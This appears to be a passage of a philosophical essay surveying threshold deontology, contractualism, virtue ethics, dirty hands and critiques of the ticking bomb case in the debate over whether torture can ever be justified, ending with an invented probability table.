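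Threshold deontologists can reply that vagueness is common throughout ethics. A shopkeeper may grab a thief's arm but may not kill him to save a loaf of bread, and nobody can say exactly how much force is too much. We don't conclude that the shopkeeper may use any amount of force, or none. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the blurred boundary should be near a thousand rather than ten or a million. Two people could agree about everything else and still put it in very different places, and neither would have much of an argument to persuade the other.

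We can think of the threshold as the point where one reason begins to outweigh another. With 999 lives at stake, the child's right is slightly the stronger consideration, and with 1,000 it is slightly the weaker. The verdict changes abruptly even though the reasons behind it barely change, so torturing her to save 999 people would fall just short of being justified rather than being an outrage. This doesn't tell us where the threshold lies, but it makes it less mysterious that a single life can change the verdict.

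On another view, the constraint stops applying at the threshold and consequentialism applies instead. Suppose torturing one child would save 1,000 people, and torturing a second child would save three more. On this view the captors should torture both, which is an unwelcome result because saving three lives would never have been enough to justify torturing the second child alone. If the constraint still has weight past the threshold, each child's right has to be outweighed separately.

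The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different objection to treating the right as a weight. He argued that a constraint with a threshold rests on comparing consequences, because it weighs the badness of breaking the constraint against the badness of keeping it. Moore replies that the wrongness of a person's own act is not just another bad outcome to be weighed against similar acts by other people. If it were, a person would have a strong reason to torture one gang member to stop the gang from torturing five prisoners. A threshold deontologist denies that such a reason exists, even though the five tortures would be just as wrong.

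Moore's reply works against ordinary consequentialism. But a consequentialist could imitate his view by telling each agent to give great extra weight to the harm she herself does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rising threshold may give the same verdicts as a theory of this kind. That need not worry Moore much, because two theories can agree about what to do but disagree about why, and perhaps only one of them can explain why the torturer owes the victim anything afterwards.

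### Adding one more person to the danger

Alexander's other objection to thresholds concerns cases just below them. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and a bomb is about to kill 999 people in an office building. The only way to learn how to disarm it is to torture the bomber's child, which is forbidden because 999 is below the threshold. An official then sends a cleaner into the building. The cleaner does nothing to help disarm the bomb, but 1,000 people are now in danger, so the captors may torture the child. They torture her, disarm the bomb, and save everyone in the building.

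Saying that the threshold is vague doesn't help, since an official could send in five hundred people and move the case from clearly below it to clearly above it. It is better to judge the official's acts together. His plan is to endanger the cleaner, torture the child and save everyone. Without the plan, 999 people would die and the cleaner would be safe, so the plan as a whole saves 999 people. That is below the threshold, so he may not carry it out.

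But suppose a second official, who had no part in the plan, finds 1,000 innocent people in danger. The cleaner's life matters as much as anyone else's, so if the threshold really is 1,000, the second official may torture the child. The first official has acted wrongly, like someone who provokes an attack so that he can kill in self-defence, but he has still made the torture permissible for the second. This is less absurd than letting him benefit from his own scheme, although the child could fairly ask why her protection should depend on where a cleaner was sent.

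### Two wrongs that help everyone

*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) presents a paradox involving much smaller harms. It challenges the belief in constraints, which absolutists and threshold deontologists share.

In Huemer's example, Mary works at a prison where two innocent prisoners, A and B, are strapped to machines that cause them pain. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much, and the second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. If both prisoners start with three units of pain, the results are as follows.

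| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

The argument against constraints then goes like this:

1. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second thing given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If there are constraints against torture, it is wrong to turn the first dial, because Mary would add to A's torture merely to give B a somewhat larger benefit.
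3. If there are constraints against torture, it is also wrong to turn the second dial after the first, because she would then be doing the same thing to B for A's sake.
4. So if there are constraints against torture, it is wrong to turn both dials.
5. But it isn't wrong to turn both dials, because this leaves both prisoners in less pain and harms nobody else.
6. So there are no constraints against torture.

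The words "given that you do the first" are important. Cutting only one of a bomb's two wires may set it off, but that doesn't mean a bomb disposal expert is forbidden to cut both at once. A high threshold doesn't help either, because each turn of a dial spares one prisoner two units of pain by inflicting one unit on the other, and that gain is far too small to justify torture.

One response is that each prisoner would agree to an increase in his own pain if Mary also turned the other dial. Huemer replies that they might refuse. A might be so indignant at being tortured at all that he agrees only to the second dial, which on its own would reduce his pain to one unit. If B likewise agrees only to the first dial, Mary has to leave both at three units, although each would prefer two.

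The more natural response is to judge the two acts together, as with the official and the cleaner. If a single dial lowered both prisoners' pain by one unit, Mary could certainly turn it, and it shouldn't matter that she has to use two. Huemer thinks this exception is ad hoc. He imagines that Mary makes the second turn ten years after the first, when she happens to meet the same prisoners in another jail. Most believers in constraints would condemn both turns, and he asks why a delay of one second should be different. But in the ten-year case there is no plan to judge, because when Mary hurt A, she had no idea that she would ever be able to make it up to him.

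Huemer gives a case that is harder for this reply to handle. Suppose Mary finds A at four units and B at one, and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. It would be strange if she had to find out who did before deciding whether she may turn the second.

A believer in constraints could reject the third premise. Turning the first dial spares B two units of pain at A's expense. A person who innocently receives stolen money has to give it back, whoever stole it. Similarly, B seems to have a weaker complaint than usual if Mary moves some of the pain back to him, whichever guard turned the first dial. Huemer rightly argues that having just helped someone doesn't entitle you to punch him on the nose, but the help in his example didn't come at a third person's expense. The comparison with stolen money is imperfect, because B had a right to be free of the pain from the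 beginning, while nobody has a right to keep stolen money.

Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way out of the paradox, but he admits that it has very counterintuitive results of its own, such as letting a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five. It seems more reasonable to revise our view of how constraints apply to combinations of acts than to abandon constraints.

### How much a vague threshold permits

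Officials could also misuse a threshold that they understand. McMahan observes that "substantially greater" is so vague that it is hard to prove officials wrong when they insist that the evil they want to avert is great enough. He thinks that in practice the lesser-evil justification tends to be "almost limitlessly permissive", and the difference between threshold deontology and consequentialism largely disappears. Nagel similarly feared that once officials start calculating, they can ease their consciences with speculation about the future of freedom, peace and prosperity.

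Nagel's demand for certainty gives some protection against justifying torture by a small chance of saving many people. Suppose an interrogator thinks that torturing an innocent witness has a one in a hundred chance of saving 100,000 people. He could claim an expected saving of 1,000 lives. But a one per cent chance is nowhere near "extremely certain", so Nagel's condition would rule out the torture however many lives might be saved. A threshold deontologist can therefore require strong evidence as well as high stakes.

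McMahan also writes that, as far as he knows, no actual case of torture has ever met a high threshold for torturing the innocent. An official who claims that his case is the first should have to provide strong evidence. The danger of abuse is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who appeals to the threshold, but it doesn't show that there is no threshold, because a moral principle can be true even if interrogators could misuse it.

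### Part liability, part lesser evil

When a captive is fully liable to be tortured, McMahan thinks it is a mistake to appeal to the lesser evil at all, because the captive has no right left to override. When a captive is only slightly responsible for a threat, as the car thief may have been, McMahan's combined justification may apply. He argues for it by first dividing the suffering between two people:

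1. Captors can prevent a disaster only by inflicting a total of 100 units of suffering, on one person or on several.
2. The first person is partly responsible for the threat, and would be liable to 80 units if that were enough to prevent the disaster.
3. The second person is not responsible at all, but the disaster is bad enough to justify inflicting 20 units on him as the lesser evil.
4. So the captors may inflict 80 units on the first person and 20 on the second.
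5. The first person isn't liable to the last 20 units either, so he is in the same position with respect to them as the second person.
6. So the captors may inflict all 100 units on the first person, 80 on grounds of liability and 20 as the lesser evil.

This lowers the threshold considerably. Suppose a lesser-evil justification requires averting ten times as much harm as is inflicted. Inflicting 100 units of harm on a wholly innocent person would then require averting 1,000. In the combined case, only the last 20 units need a lesser-evil justification, so averting 200 would be enough to justify them.

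The fifth step is open to question. Twenty units might mean an unpleasant afternoon for someone who is otherwise comfortable, but they could be unbearable for someone already suffering 80. McMahan can avoid this problem by measuring each unit by how bad it is for the person who bears it at the time. The argument then works, but it is much harder to apply to real people. The two parts of the justification also depend on each other. On McMahan's view, nobody is liable to suffering that averts nothing, and 80 units alone would avert nothing here, so the captors can't justify the first 80 unless they can also justify the last 20.

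Moore discusses a terrorist's wife who could help to prevent an attack but won't speak, and whose responsibility is hard to judge. He suggests that someone who refuses without good reason to prevent a great harm may be liable to harsh treatment, but that she might have a good reason, such as a death threat from her husband's organisation. If she keeps quiet out of loyalty, she might be liable to, say, 30 of the 100 units of suffering needed, and her captors would have to justify the other 70 as the lesser evil. If she keeps quiet because the organisation will kill her, they may have to justify all 100 that way.

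## Contractualism, virtue ethics and dirty hands

Nagel thought an interrogator should be able to justify what he does to the prisoner in front of him, not just to the world at large. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong on a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This does not involve adding up harms or starting from a list of forbidden acts.

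### Comparing complaints one by one

We identify these principles by comparing the different ones that we could all adopt, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Each person can object to a principle because of the burden it would place on him, but he can't add his objection to other people's. Scanlon gives the example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as an hour of agony. For the same reason, a contractualist can condemn torturing a prisoner to entertain a billion sadists.

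In the ticking bomb case there are lives at stake instead. Suppose we have to choose between a ban on torturing captives and a principle that lets captors torture, for up to an hour, someone who has planted a deadly bomb and could tell them where it is. The contractualist case for the permission goes like this:

1. The bomber's objection to the permission is that he would suffer an hour of agony.
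2. Each potential victim's objection to the ban is that she would die.
3. Losing the rest of one's life is usually a greater loss than an hour of agony.
4. The bomber can avoid the agony by saying where the bomb is, which he ought to do anyway, while the victim can do nothing to save herself.
5. So her objection to the ban is stronger than his objection to the permission.
6. So she could reasonably reject the ban, he could not reasonably reject the permission, and the torture is not wrong.

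The fourth step reflects Scanlon's view that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a good opportunity to avoid it.

The argument doesn't depend on how many people the bomb would kill. If it justifies torture to save a city, it also justifies torture to save one night watchman in an empty warehouse. And if the torture would be so long and severe that death would be better, the bomber's loss would be greater than any one victim's, even if there were a million victims. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally serious objections, but this doesn't apply when one objection is clearly stronger. Anyone who would torture a man to save a city, but not to save one or two people, will find this hard to accept.

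If we compare only losses, captors could also torture the terrorist's small child to save the night watchman, since she would lose no more from an hour of torture than her father would. Scanlon avoids this by allowing objections that don't depend on how much a person loses. The child can object that she is innocent, that she can't end the pain, and that her captors are using her. But once such objections count, someone who agrees with Sussman can add that torture turns the terrorist against himself. Contractualists then have to decide how much weight that objection deserves, which their formula doesn't determine.

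### The innocent captive

A principle permitting torture applies to everyone who would live under it, including people whom officials would torture by mistake. An innocent captive has nothing to disclose, so his hour of torture could easily become several days, and his objection is far stronger than the bomber's. How much his objection counts depends on whether contractualists assess it *ex post*, by what actually happens to each person, or *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand.

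Suppose that in a country of fifty million people, permitting torture would save 500 lives but lead officials to torture fifty innocent people. Beforehand, each citizen has a one in a million chance of being an innocent victim and a one in 100,000 chance of being saved. On the *ex ante* approach, it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject the permission. On the *ex post* approach, an innocent victim can object that he will suffer for days and that nothing he says will end it. For some of the fifty this may be as bad as death, and each of them can also complain that officials are inflicting it on him.

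The risks are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If all fifty come from a minority of 100,000 people who share the terrorists' nationality, each member of that minority has a one in 2,000 chance of being tortured by mistake, which is fifty times the chance of being saved. Members of the minority could reasonably reject the permission even on the *ex ante* approach, unless death is at least fifty times as bad as days of undeserved torture.

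The *ex ante* approach also seems to permit choosing an innocent person by lot and torturing her if that would save enough people, because everyone's chance of being chosen would be tiny. A contractualist can avoid this by requiring officials to justify each stage of their plan to the person it affects. But officials would then also have to justify torture to a man already in a cell, whose chance of suffering is no longer tiny.

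*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we should discount a complaint by the objective chance of harm, not by how uncertain we are. In an interrogation, the captors may be 90 per cent sure that their prisoner is guilty, but whether he is guilty is already settled. If he is innocent, their confidence reflects only their ignorance, and his complaint keeps its full weight. But the captors have to decide without knowing whether the complaint is an innocent person's or a bomber's.

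*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that the objections of people we know to exist take priority over objections that may belong to no one. In the ticking bomb case, the interrogators know that the bomb will have victims. When they only suspect a plot, the prisoner certainly exists but there may be no victims, so his objection to being tortured takes priority.

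The need to compensate victims is another reason to prefer the *ex post* approach here. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualists can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. If the police torture a man for three days by mistake, he is surely owed more than an explanation that the odds were in his favour beforehand.

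### What a good person would do

Virtue ethicists begin with character. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse holds that the right act is normally what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. But she makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, from which even a virtuous person can't emerge with her life unmarred. Such a person may make the right decision and still do something too terrible to call right or good. She won't do it eagerly or coolly, and it will haunt her afterwards. This lets a virtue ethicist advise someone to torture the bomber without admiring the act. Kramer also thinks that torture stains the torturer whatever the circumstances, but he derives from this a duty not to torture, whereas Hursthouse's view allows that someone could suffer this damage even though she decided well.

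It is less clear that a virtuous person would decide to torture. *A Defense of Torture* (Allhoff, 2005) argues that she would. Allhoff begins with particular virtues and finds that they conflict, since torturing someone is unfriendly but so is letting people die. He then considers David Hume's view that justice rests on self-interest, and asks us to imagine that the virtuous person is in the building with the bomb. But it would be very odd if being near a bomb made torture more just. Allhoff finally sets aside theories of particular virtues and argues that a virtuous person in a tragic dilemma takes the least vicious course. He supposes that one act of torture is less vicious than allowing many deaths.

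But we can't measure vice by the number of deaths. A person who can't bring herself to hurt a man tied to a chair may still care deeply about the people in the city. Allhoff could say that she cares more about her own purity than about their lives. That would be a fault, but she may be thinking of the prisoner rather than herself. Hursthouse accepts that in some dilemmas two virtuous people could choose differently, and this may be one of them.

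A virtue ethicist also has to ask how someone came to be able to torture. Hursthouse discusses a man who has got two women pregnant by promising to marry each of them. One choice may now be better than the other, but a virtuous person would never have been in his position. The same is true of a skilled interrogator who has learned to torture by practising on other prisoners. A compassionate beginner might be too gentle to get an answer, or so clumsy that the bomber passes out. This is a strong reason not to train torturers, but it doesn't cover cases that require no training, such as a desperate father beating a kidnapper.

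### The leader who gives the order

Political leaders don't need the skill either, because they can order someone else to torture. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He often condemned torture during the campaign, and he believes it is wrong "not just sometimes, but always". When he arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate, he faces an early version of the ticking bomb case. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows the location of bombs set to go off within twenty-four hours. The politician gives the order.

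Walzer thinks that a politician can be right to order torture and still commit a moral crime by doing so. The politician ought to feel guilty and to believe that he *is* guilty. Walzer calls this having dirty hands, a phrase he takes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, and he writes of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". He thinks an official who refused to give the order might be too scrupulous for politics, while one who gave it without guilt would not be moral enough for the job.

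Sadness would not be enough for Walzer's politician, because he has done wrong and knows it. St Augustine described a soldier who grieves over killing even though his war is just, but Augustine didn't think the soldier had done anything wrong.

A utilitarian can agree that the politician should feel guilty, because people who feel guilty about breaking good rules are slower to break them. Walzer replies that once the politician accepts that he has done nothing wrong and that his guilt is merely useful, he will probably stop feeling it. Walzer also points out that a utilitarian who encourages the guilt is making an innocent man suffer for the general good.

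Walzer argues that a politician who orders torture remains guilty even if it saves lives. He rejects a view he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that the politician commits a crime only if the torture fails to save anyone. Walzer answers that the victims might forgive the politician when they see the happy result, but "history has no powers of absolution".

Walzer also distrusts leaders who make a show of their anguish. The sociologist Max Weber admired the politician who knowingly gives up his soul to do what his office requires. But such a man decides for himself how much he will suffer, and Walzer suspects him of masochism or hypocrisy. He prefers the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for their cause and then accept execution. Walzer would like politicians with dirty hands to pay a definite price too, though he sees nobody who could make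 them pay it. (Whether courts should punish an official who was right to torture is a question about the law.)

### Guilt or regret

Walzer's claim looks like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that he means the whole act, in its circumstances, is both wrong and right. This goes further than saying that the order is wrong in one respect and right in another, or that it would normally be wrong but is right this time. The philosophers Nick and de Wijze note that both supporters and critics of dirty hands have had to engage with Walzer's essay for fifty years.

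Kai Nielsen, one of the most persistent critics of the idea of dirty hands, called it "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He rejects it again in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007). In his view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. The leader may well feel guilty, but that does not mean he is guilty.

Walzer uses the example of a firing squad to argue that the guilt is sometimes real. Firing squads often give some of their members blanks without saying who has them, so that no soldier knows whether he has killed anyone. If the execution is justified, this is a kindness to innocent soldiers. But if a soldier believes that the condemned man is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer argues that he can't have been serious about his belief. The example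 shows that guilt based on a moral conviction is different from squeamishness, but it doesn't show that the conviction is true. Nielsen could say that if the soldier ought to take part, he should conclude that taking part is dreadful but not wrong.

One way to remove the contradiction is to say that the order is morally wrong but politically necessary, and that necessity sometimes overrides morality. But saving people from being blown up in their homes is itself a very strong moral reason.

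More plausibly, the politician owes it to the residents to find the bombs and owes it to the rebel not to torture him. If the first duty is weightier, he ought to give the order, even though he wrongs the rebel by giving it. This is consistent, and it involves more than regret, because he now owes the rebel an apology and compensation. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations". But this is just the lesser-evil justification, and it doesn't show that the politician is guilty, as Walzer wants, since someone who misses a lunch appointment to help an injured pedestrian also owes an apology without being guilty of anything.

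Torture is far worse than missing lunch, so the politician should feel much more than mild embarrassment. Bernard Williams wrote that someone who faces a real moral conflict will have reason for "regret at the deepest level" whatever he does. The politician has reason for such regret, and because he ordered the torture, it differs from the sorrow of someone who only reads about it. But calling him guilty normally implies that he should have acted differently, which Walzer denies. The coherent part of Walzer's idea is therefore that the politician has gravely wronged someone, not that he deserves blame.

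Even this depends on whether the rebel is responsible for the bombs. Walzer leaves that open, suggesting that the rebel might have opposed them at rebel meetings, and says that he doesn't deserve torture in either case. But liability doesn't depend on desert. If McMahan is right that a bomber forfeits his right not to be tortured for the information, the politician doesn't wrong a guilty rebel by torturing him, and his hands are dirty only if the rebel is innocent, as he would be if he had argued against the bombing.

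Walzer later restricted dirty hands to emergencies that threaten the survival of a whole community. His own example no longer qualifies, because the bombs would kill many people but not destroy the city or its way of life.

### Whether torture is a special case

In *Liberal Democratic Torture*, Lukes (2006) accepts that dirty hands are real. He sees two "ruthless" ways to deny this. A consequentialist can say that whatever has the best results is simply right, and an absolutist can say that we must never do wrong, whatever the consequences. Lukes quotes Irfan Khawaja, who calls doing what is really necessary to protect rights "simply what has to be done" and denies that it is an evil of any kind.

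Lukes argues that torture differs from other dirty acts of politics, most of which a democracy can deal with. A minister who is caught lying can resign, and a committee can review a secret operation afterwards. Torture combines concealment, which keeps citizens from judging what officials do in their name, with violence against someone defenceless. Lukes thinks a liberal democracy can't openly accept any torture as legitimate without undermining itself.

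Lukes draws on an argument that the sociologist Émile Durkheim made during the Dreyfus affair, when many French conservatives put the army's authority above justice for one wrongly convicted officer. Durkheim replied that respect for the individual was the only creed the French still shared, so violating one man's rights endangered the whole society. Lukes fears that citizens of a country that tortures will lose habits they rely on without thinking, such as restraint towards people in their power, though he doesn't expect the country to collapse. He concludes that liberal democracies should refuse even to weigh the benefits of torture against its harms.

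This is a serious reason for officials not to make torture a policy, but it is hard to reconcile with Lukes's acceptance of dirty hands. Walzer's politician has to compare the lives at stake with what he will do to the rebel before he can conclude that he ought to order the torture. If he must refuse to compare them, he is in much the same position as Lukes's ruthless moralist. The argument also gives little reason against torture by a private person, or against a single act that never becomes public. Lukes would rightly answer that secrecy is part of what is wrong with torture by governments, but that doesn't help us judge the father who beats a kidnapper and then gives himself up.

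### Allhoff's argument from every theory

Allhoff tries to avoid choosing between moral theories. If one of several theories must be true, and all of them lead to the same conclusion, we can accept that conclusion without knowing which theory is true. His argument is roughly this:

1. One of the leading moral theories is true.
2. All of them except Kant's permit torture in an idealised ticking bomb case.
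3. Kant's theory forbids it, but Kant's theory is false.
4. So torture is permissible in that case.

In Allhoff's version of the case, the captors are certain of everything, millions or even billions of people may be in danger, and comparatively mild torture could be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with defenders of torture who are often consequentialists, but he means his argument to persuade non-consequentialists too.

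The example plainly works for act utilitarians, because Allhoff can adjust it until torture has the best results. He treats rule utilitarians who allow no exceptions the same way he treats Kantians.

His argument about other believers in rights is weaker than it needs to be. He prefers the view that we should minimise violations of rights, which he admits in a note is a form of consequentialism. Most people who believe in constraints reject this view. He then points out that Nozick's worry about sacrificing innocent people doesn't apply to a terrorist, and that Nozick didn't insist on constraints in a catastrophe. This second argument is better, and Moore's thresholds and McMahan's account of liability lead to the same conclusion.

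Social contract theories can be used to argue for or against torture. Allhoff argues that self-interested people would agree to permit it, since they are much more likely to be a bomb's victims than to plant one. For a fairer kind of contract he turns to John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. Allhoff argues that Rawls's first principle, which gives everyone the most extensive equal liberties, favours saving lives over sparing the terrorist, because the dead have no liberties. Yet in a note he says that Rawls's rule about the worst position would count against legislating for torture. The rule would do so only if being tortured is worse than being killed. Rawls also designed his principles for the basic institutions of a society, so they don't directly settle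 what an interrogator should do. Allhoff concedes that some contractualists may have to forbid torture, and says he will answer them with his argument against Kant.

Allhoff also considers pluralists, such as W. D. Ross, who think that several basic duties can outweigh one another, and particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, who think that no moral principle holds without exception. Ross's followers can easily accept that a duty to save millions outweighs a duty not to injure one man. Allhoff says only that particularists can't rule torture out in advance, so it must be permissible in some possible case. But that might not be the ticking bomb case. Allhoff also set out to show that torture is sometimes morally *required*, which doesn't follow from its being permissible.

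Against Kant, Allhoff argues that torture is self-evidently permissible in his example, so a theory that forbids it must be false. For readers who don't believe in self-evident moral truths, he adds that we should be more confident about the example than about any moral theory. His only reply to critics who disagree is to "suspect" them of being intellectually disingenuous. That is unfair to Charles Fried, who understands the example and would still refuse to torture. Allhoff's argument also makes his survey of moral theories unnecessary. If we can refute Kant by assuming that torture is permissible in the example, we have already accepted the conclusion and don't need to ask what the other theories imply.

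Allhoff may have conceded too much, since *The Kantian Case Against Torture* found no sound Kantian argument for an absolute moral ban. But not all opponents of torture are Kantians. Tollefsen bases his ban on natural law, a much older tradition that Allhoff leaves out of his survey, and it applies however many lives are at stake. The survey does show that people with very different moral theories can accept torture in an extreme case, which should carry some weight with undecided readers, but it gives Tollefsen no reason to change his mind.

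## What the ticking bomb case can show

Allhoff is more confident that torture is permissible in the ticking bomb case than he is in any moral theory that conflicts with that verdict. Many opponents of torture, including some who accept the verdict, think the example shows less than he believes. They object that real captors don't know what the captors in the story know, and that repeating the story makes torture easier to accept.

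### What the story leaves out

Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and sociology, believes that torture is always wrong. But in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* (2005) she sets that belief aside and asks whether real interrogators are ever in the position that the story describes. She finds four unrealistic assumptions in it:

- One person decides, alone with the terrorist. In reality a professional interrogator follows an institution's rules, so the question is whether a nation should have a policy of torture.
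- The bomb certainly exists. Real officials are more likely to wonder whether there is a bomb at all.
- The captive knows where it is. Real officials seldom know whether a suspect has any useful information.
- What he says under torture will be true, and will come in time to be useful.

Scheppele thinks a hypothetical case is valuable only if we can transfer our intuitions about it to real decisions. The less a real situation resembles the hypothetical case, the more reluctant we should be to condone torture.

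In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Henry Shue distinguishes two ways of improving on reality. Idealisation adds attractive features that real cases lack, such as certainty that the captive is the right man, while abstraction removes unattractive features that real cases have, such as the organisation that trains and employs torturers. Bob Brecher makes the related point in *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007) that an amateur is unlikely to get the truth out of a determined terrorist within hours, so the story needs a professional torturer, which means torture must exist as a profession.

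According to this objection, the more reliably torture works in the example, the more skilful the torturer must be, and he must have practised on other prisoners or learned from someone who did. The story leaves out what those prisoners suffered. A defender can answer that nothing the torturer does now will change their past suffering. That is a good answer about a single act, but not for a government deciding whether to train torturers. The objection also doesn't apply to cases that need no special skill, such as the Mook kidnapping.

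Luban thinks that ticking bomb stories rest on assumptions that amount to "intellectual fraud". People picture a single emergency and agree to torture in it, and then officials cite their agreement in support of a standing practice. Scheppele describes a similar slide, which goes roughly like this:

1. Torture would be right in the ticking bomb case.
2. So torture is not always wrong.
3. So whether torture is right depends only on how much is at stake.
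4. In a war on terrorism, a great deal is at stake.
5. So the government may torture suspected terrorists.

The second step follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from the second. Whether torture is right may also depend on the captive's guilt, how strong the evidence is, and whether the captors have tried everything else.

### What the story can refute

McMahan also opposes any policy of torture, but he thinks the ticking bomb case is as respectable as the trolley cases and more realistic than most philosophical examples. An invented case can isolate the one feature we want to test, without the many details of real events that can distract us. Allhoff's 2012 book, *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture*, also defends simplified cases as a way to test a principle.

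McMahan is partly answering Albie Sachs, a South African lawyer and later a judge, whom the apartheid police tortured. Sachs finds it horrific to discuss torture through imaginary situations, and writes instead about what happened to him. McMahan thinks Sachs's account is so powerful because Sachs was an innocent and admirable man in the hands of an unjust regime. He says he would react quite differently if the victim had been one of the regime's jailers, and Sachs's comrades had beaten him and kept him awake until he revealed where to find the keys to the cells in which other prisoners were being tortured. A true story can therefore mislead us as easily as an invented one if we generalise from it to victims unlike Sachs.

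Absolutism is the claim that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance, so a single possible exception refutes it, however unlikely. In the same way, the number two refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd, even though it is the only even prime. Absolutists therefore cannot defend their view by saying that the ticking bomb case never happens. But the case refutes absolutism only if torture would be permissible in it, which Charles Fried denies.

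If McMahan is right, absolutism is false. It doesn't follow that anyone has ever been justified in torturing, or that the law should allow it. The case also doesn't show whether the torture would be permissible because of the terrorist's guilt or because of the number of lives at stake.

If the critics are right that no real case meets all the stipulations, nobody can defend an actual act of torture just by citing the ticking bomb case. But to conclude that every actual act of torture is wrong, the critics also need the premise that torture is permissible only when every stipulation holds, and few people who would allow torture in an emergency believe that.

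McMahan adds that soldiers and counter-terrorism agents may face what looks like a compelling case for torture, and that philosophers should help them tell whether it really is one. This is a good reason to discuss imaginary cases, but mainly ones that include the doubts an agent would have, because someone who has thought only about the perfect version has had no practice dealing with those doubts.

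### Whether the debate itself does harm

Wolfendale (2019), in *The Torture Debate and the Toleration of Torture*, asks why philosophers debate whether torture could be justified. She draws on the philosopher Marcia Baron's observation that people are expected to say whether they would torture someone to prevent a catastrophe, but not whether they would rape someone. An example about rape would test absolutism just as well. Torturers often use sexual violence, so anyone who defends torture in an emergency can't rule out sexual violence in every circumstance without accepting an absolute ban.

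Wolfendale's explanation is that people already think of torture, unlike rape, as something a state might legitimately do to defend itself. She calls the willingness to construct and defend cases of justified torture a form of imaginative toleration. She thinks it also reflects ignorance, because people who construct these cases treat torture as something Americans might do one day, even though American police, soldiers and intelligence officers have been doing it for decades.

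The comparison with rape seriously challenges McMahan here, as it did his view that people can forfeit the right not to be tortured. He could consistently say that rape would also be permissible if enough were at stake, but that is hard to accept. Still, the comparison doesn't show that he is wrong about the bomber.

People in power certainly do use the story. Scheppele mentions General Albano Harguindeguy, who helped to run Argentina's "dirty war" against opponents of the military regime. He defended torturing them by imagining a bomb in an apartment building with two hundred residents. Edward Hall, in a 2022 article for the Prindle Institute, writes that Theresa May and Boris Johnson both invoked ticking bomb scenarios when they gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Patrick Finnegan, a dean at the American military academy West Point, had trouble persuading cadets to take the laws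 of war seriously because they had seen the television series *24*, whose hero tortures terrorists, according to Pacific Standard's *For Some, Might Torture Be Its Own Reward?*

None of this shows that philosophers' discussions made torture more common. Argentina's generals would surely have tortured people without them, and Wolfendale herself thinks that the state's use of torture is one reason people are willing to imagine justifying it. If the discussions do some harm, that is a reason to take care over how and where to hold them, but it is not evidence that torturing the bomber is wrong. McMahan also thinks that insisting on absolutism is bad tactics, because the example is so persuasive that torture's defenders will conclude that their opponents are "obtuse or naïve".

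### Putting the doubts back

We can see how much the stipulations matter by replacing certainty with probabilities. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Chance | Chance that all the conditions so far are met |
|---|---|---|
| There is a real bomb | 80% | 80% |
| The captors have one of the plotters | 60% | 48% |
| He knows where the bomb is | 70% | 34% |
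| Under torture, he tells the truth in time | 30% | 10% |
| The authorities then stop the bomb | 70% | 7% |

None of these estimates is especially pessimistic, yet torture has only about a 7 per cent chance of stopping the bomb. Suppose ordinary questioning has a 4 per cent chance. Torture then adds only about 3 percentage points, and an act consequentialist should judge torture by that difference.

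Torture saves 0.3 lives on average if the bomb threatens ten people, and thirty if it threatens a thousand. Suppose we count the captive's suffering as half as bad as a death and, for now, ignore harm to anyone else. Torture is then wrong when ten lives are at stake, because 0.3 is less than 0.5, but right when a thousand are. The break-even point is about seventeen lives. If torture were certain to work and nothing else would, saving one life would be enough to justify it.

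The wider effects of torture can raise this number a great deal. Torture might provoke revenge attacks, send investigators after false leads or spread to other prisoners. If these effects are as bad as five deaths on average, more than 180 lives must be at stake. If they are as bad as forty deaths, even a thousand lives are not enough.

Uncertainty therefore weakens the consequentialist case without ruling torture out. As long as torture improves the chance of stopping the bomb, consequentialists must accept that it is justified if the bomb is large enough. This should worry them, because an official who wants to torture someone can always justify it by imagining a larger bomb.

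But if torture works less well than questioning, no number of lives can justify it. If the captive's chance of telling the truth in time under torture is 15 per cent instead of 30, the chance of stopping the bomb falls to about 3.5 per cent, below the 4 per cent for questioning. With a thousand people in danger, torture would then lead to about five more deaths on average than questioning, and the difference would grow with the number of people in danger. The consequentialist argument therefore depends heavily on how well torture works in practice compared with other methods.

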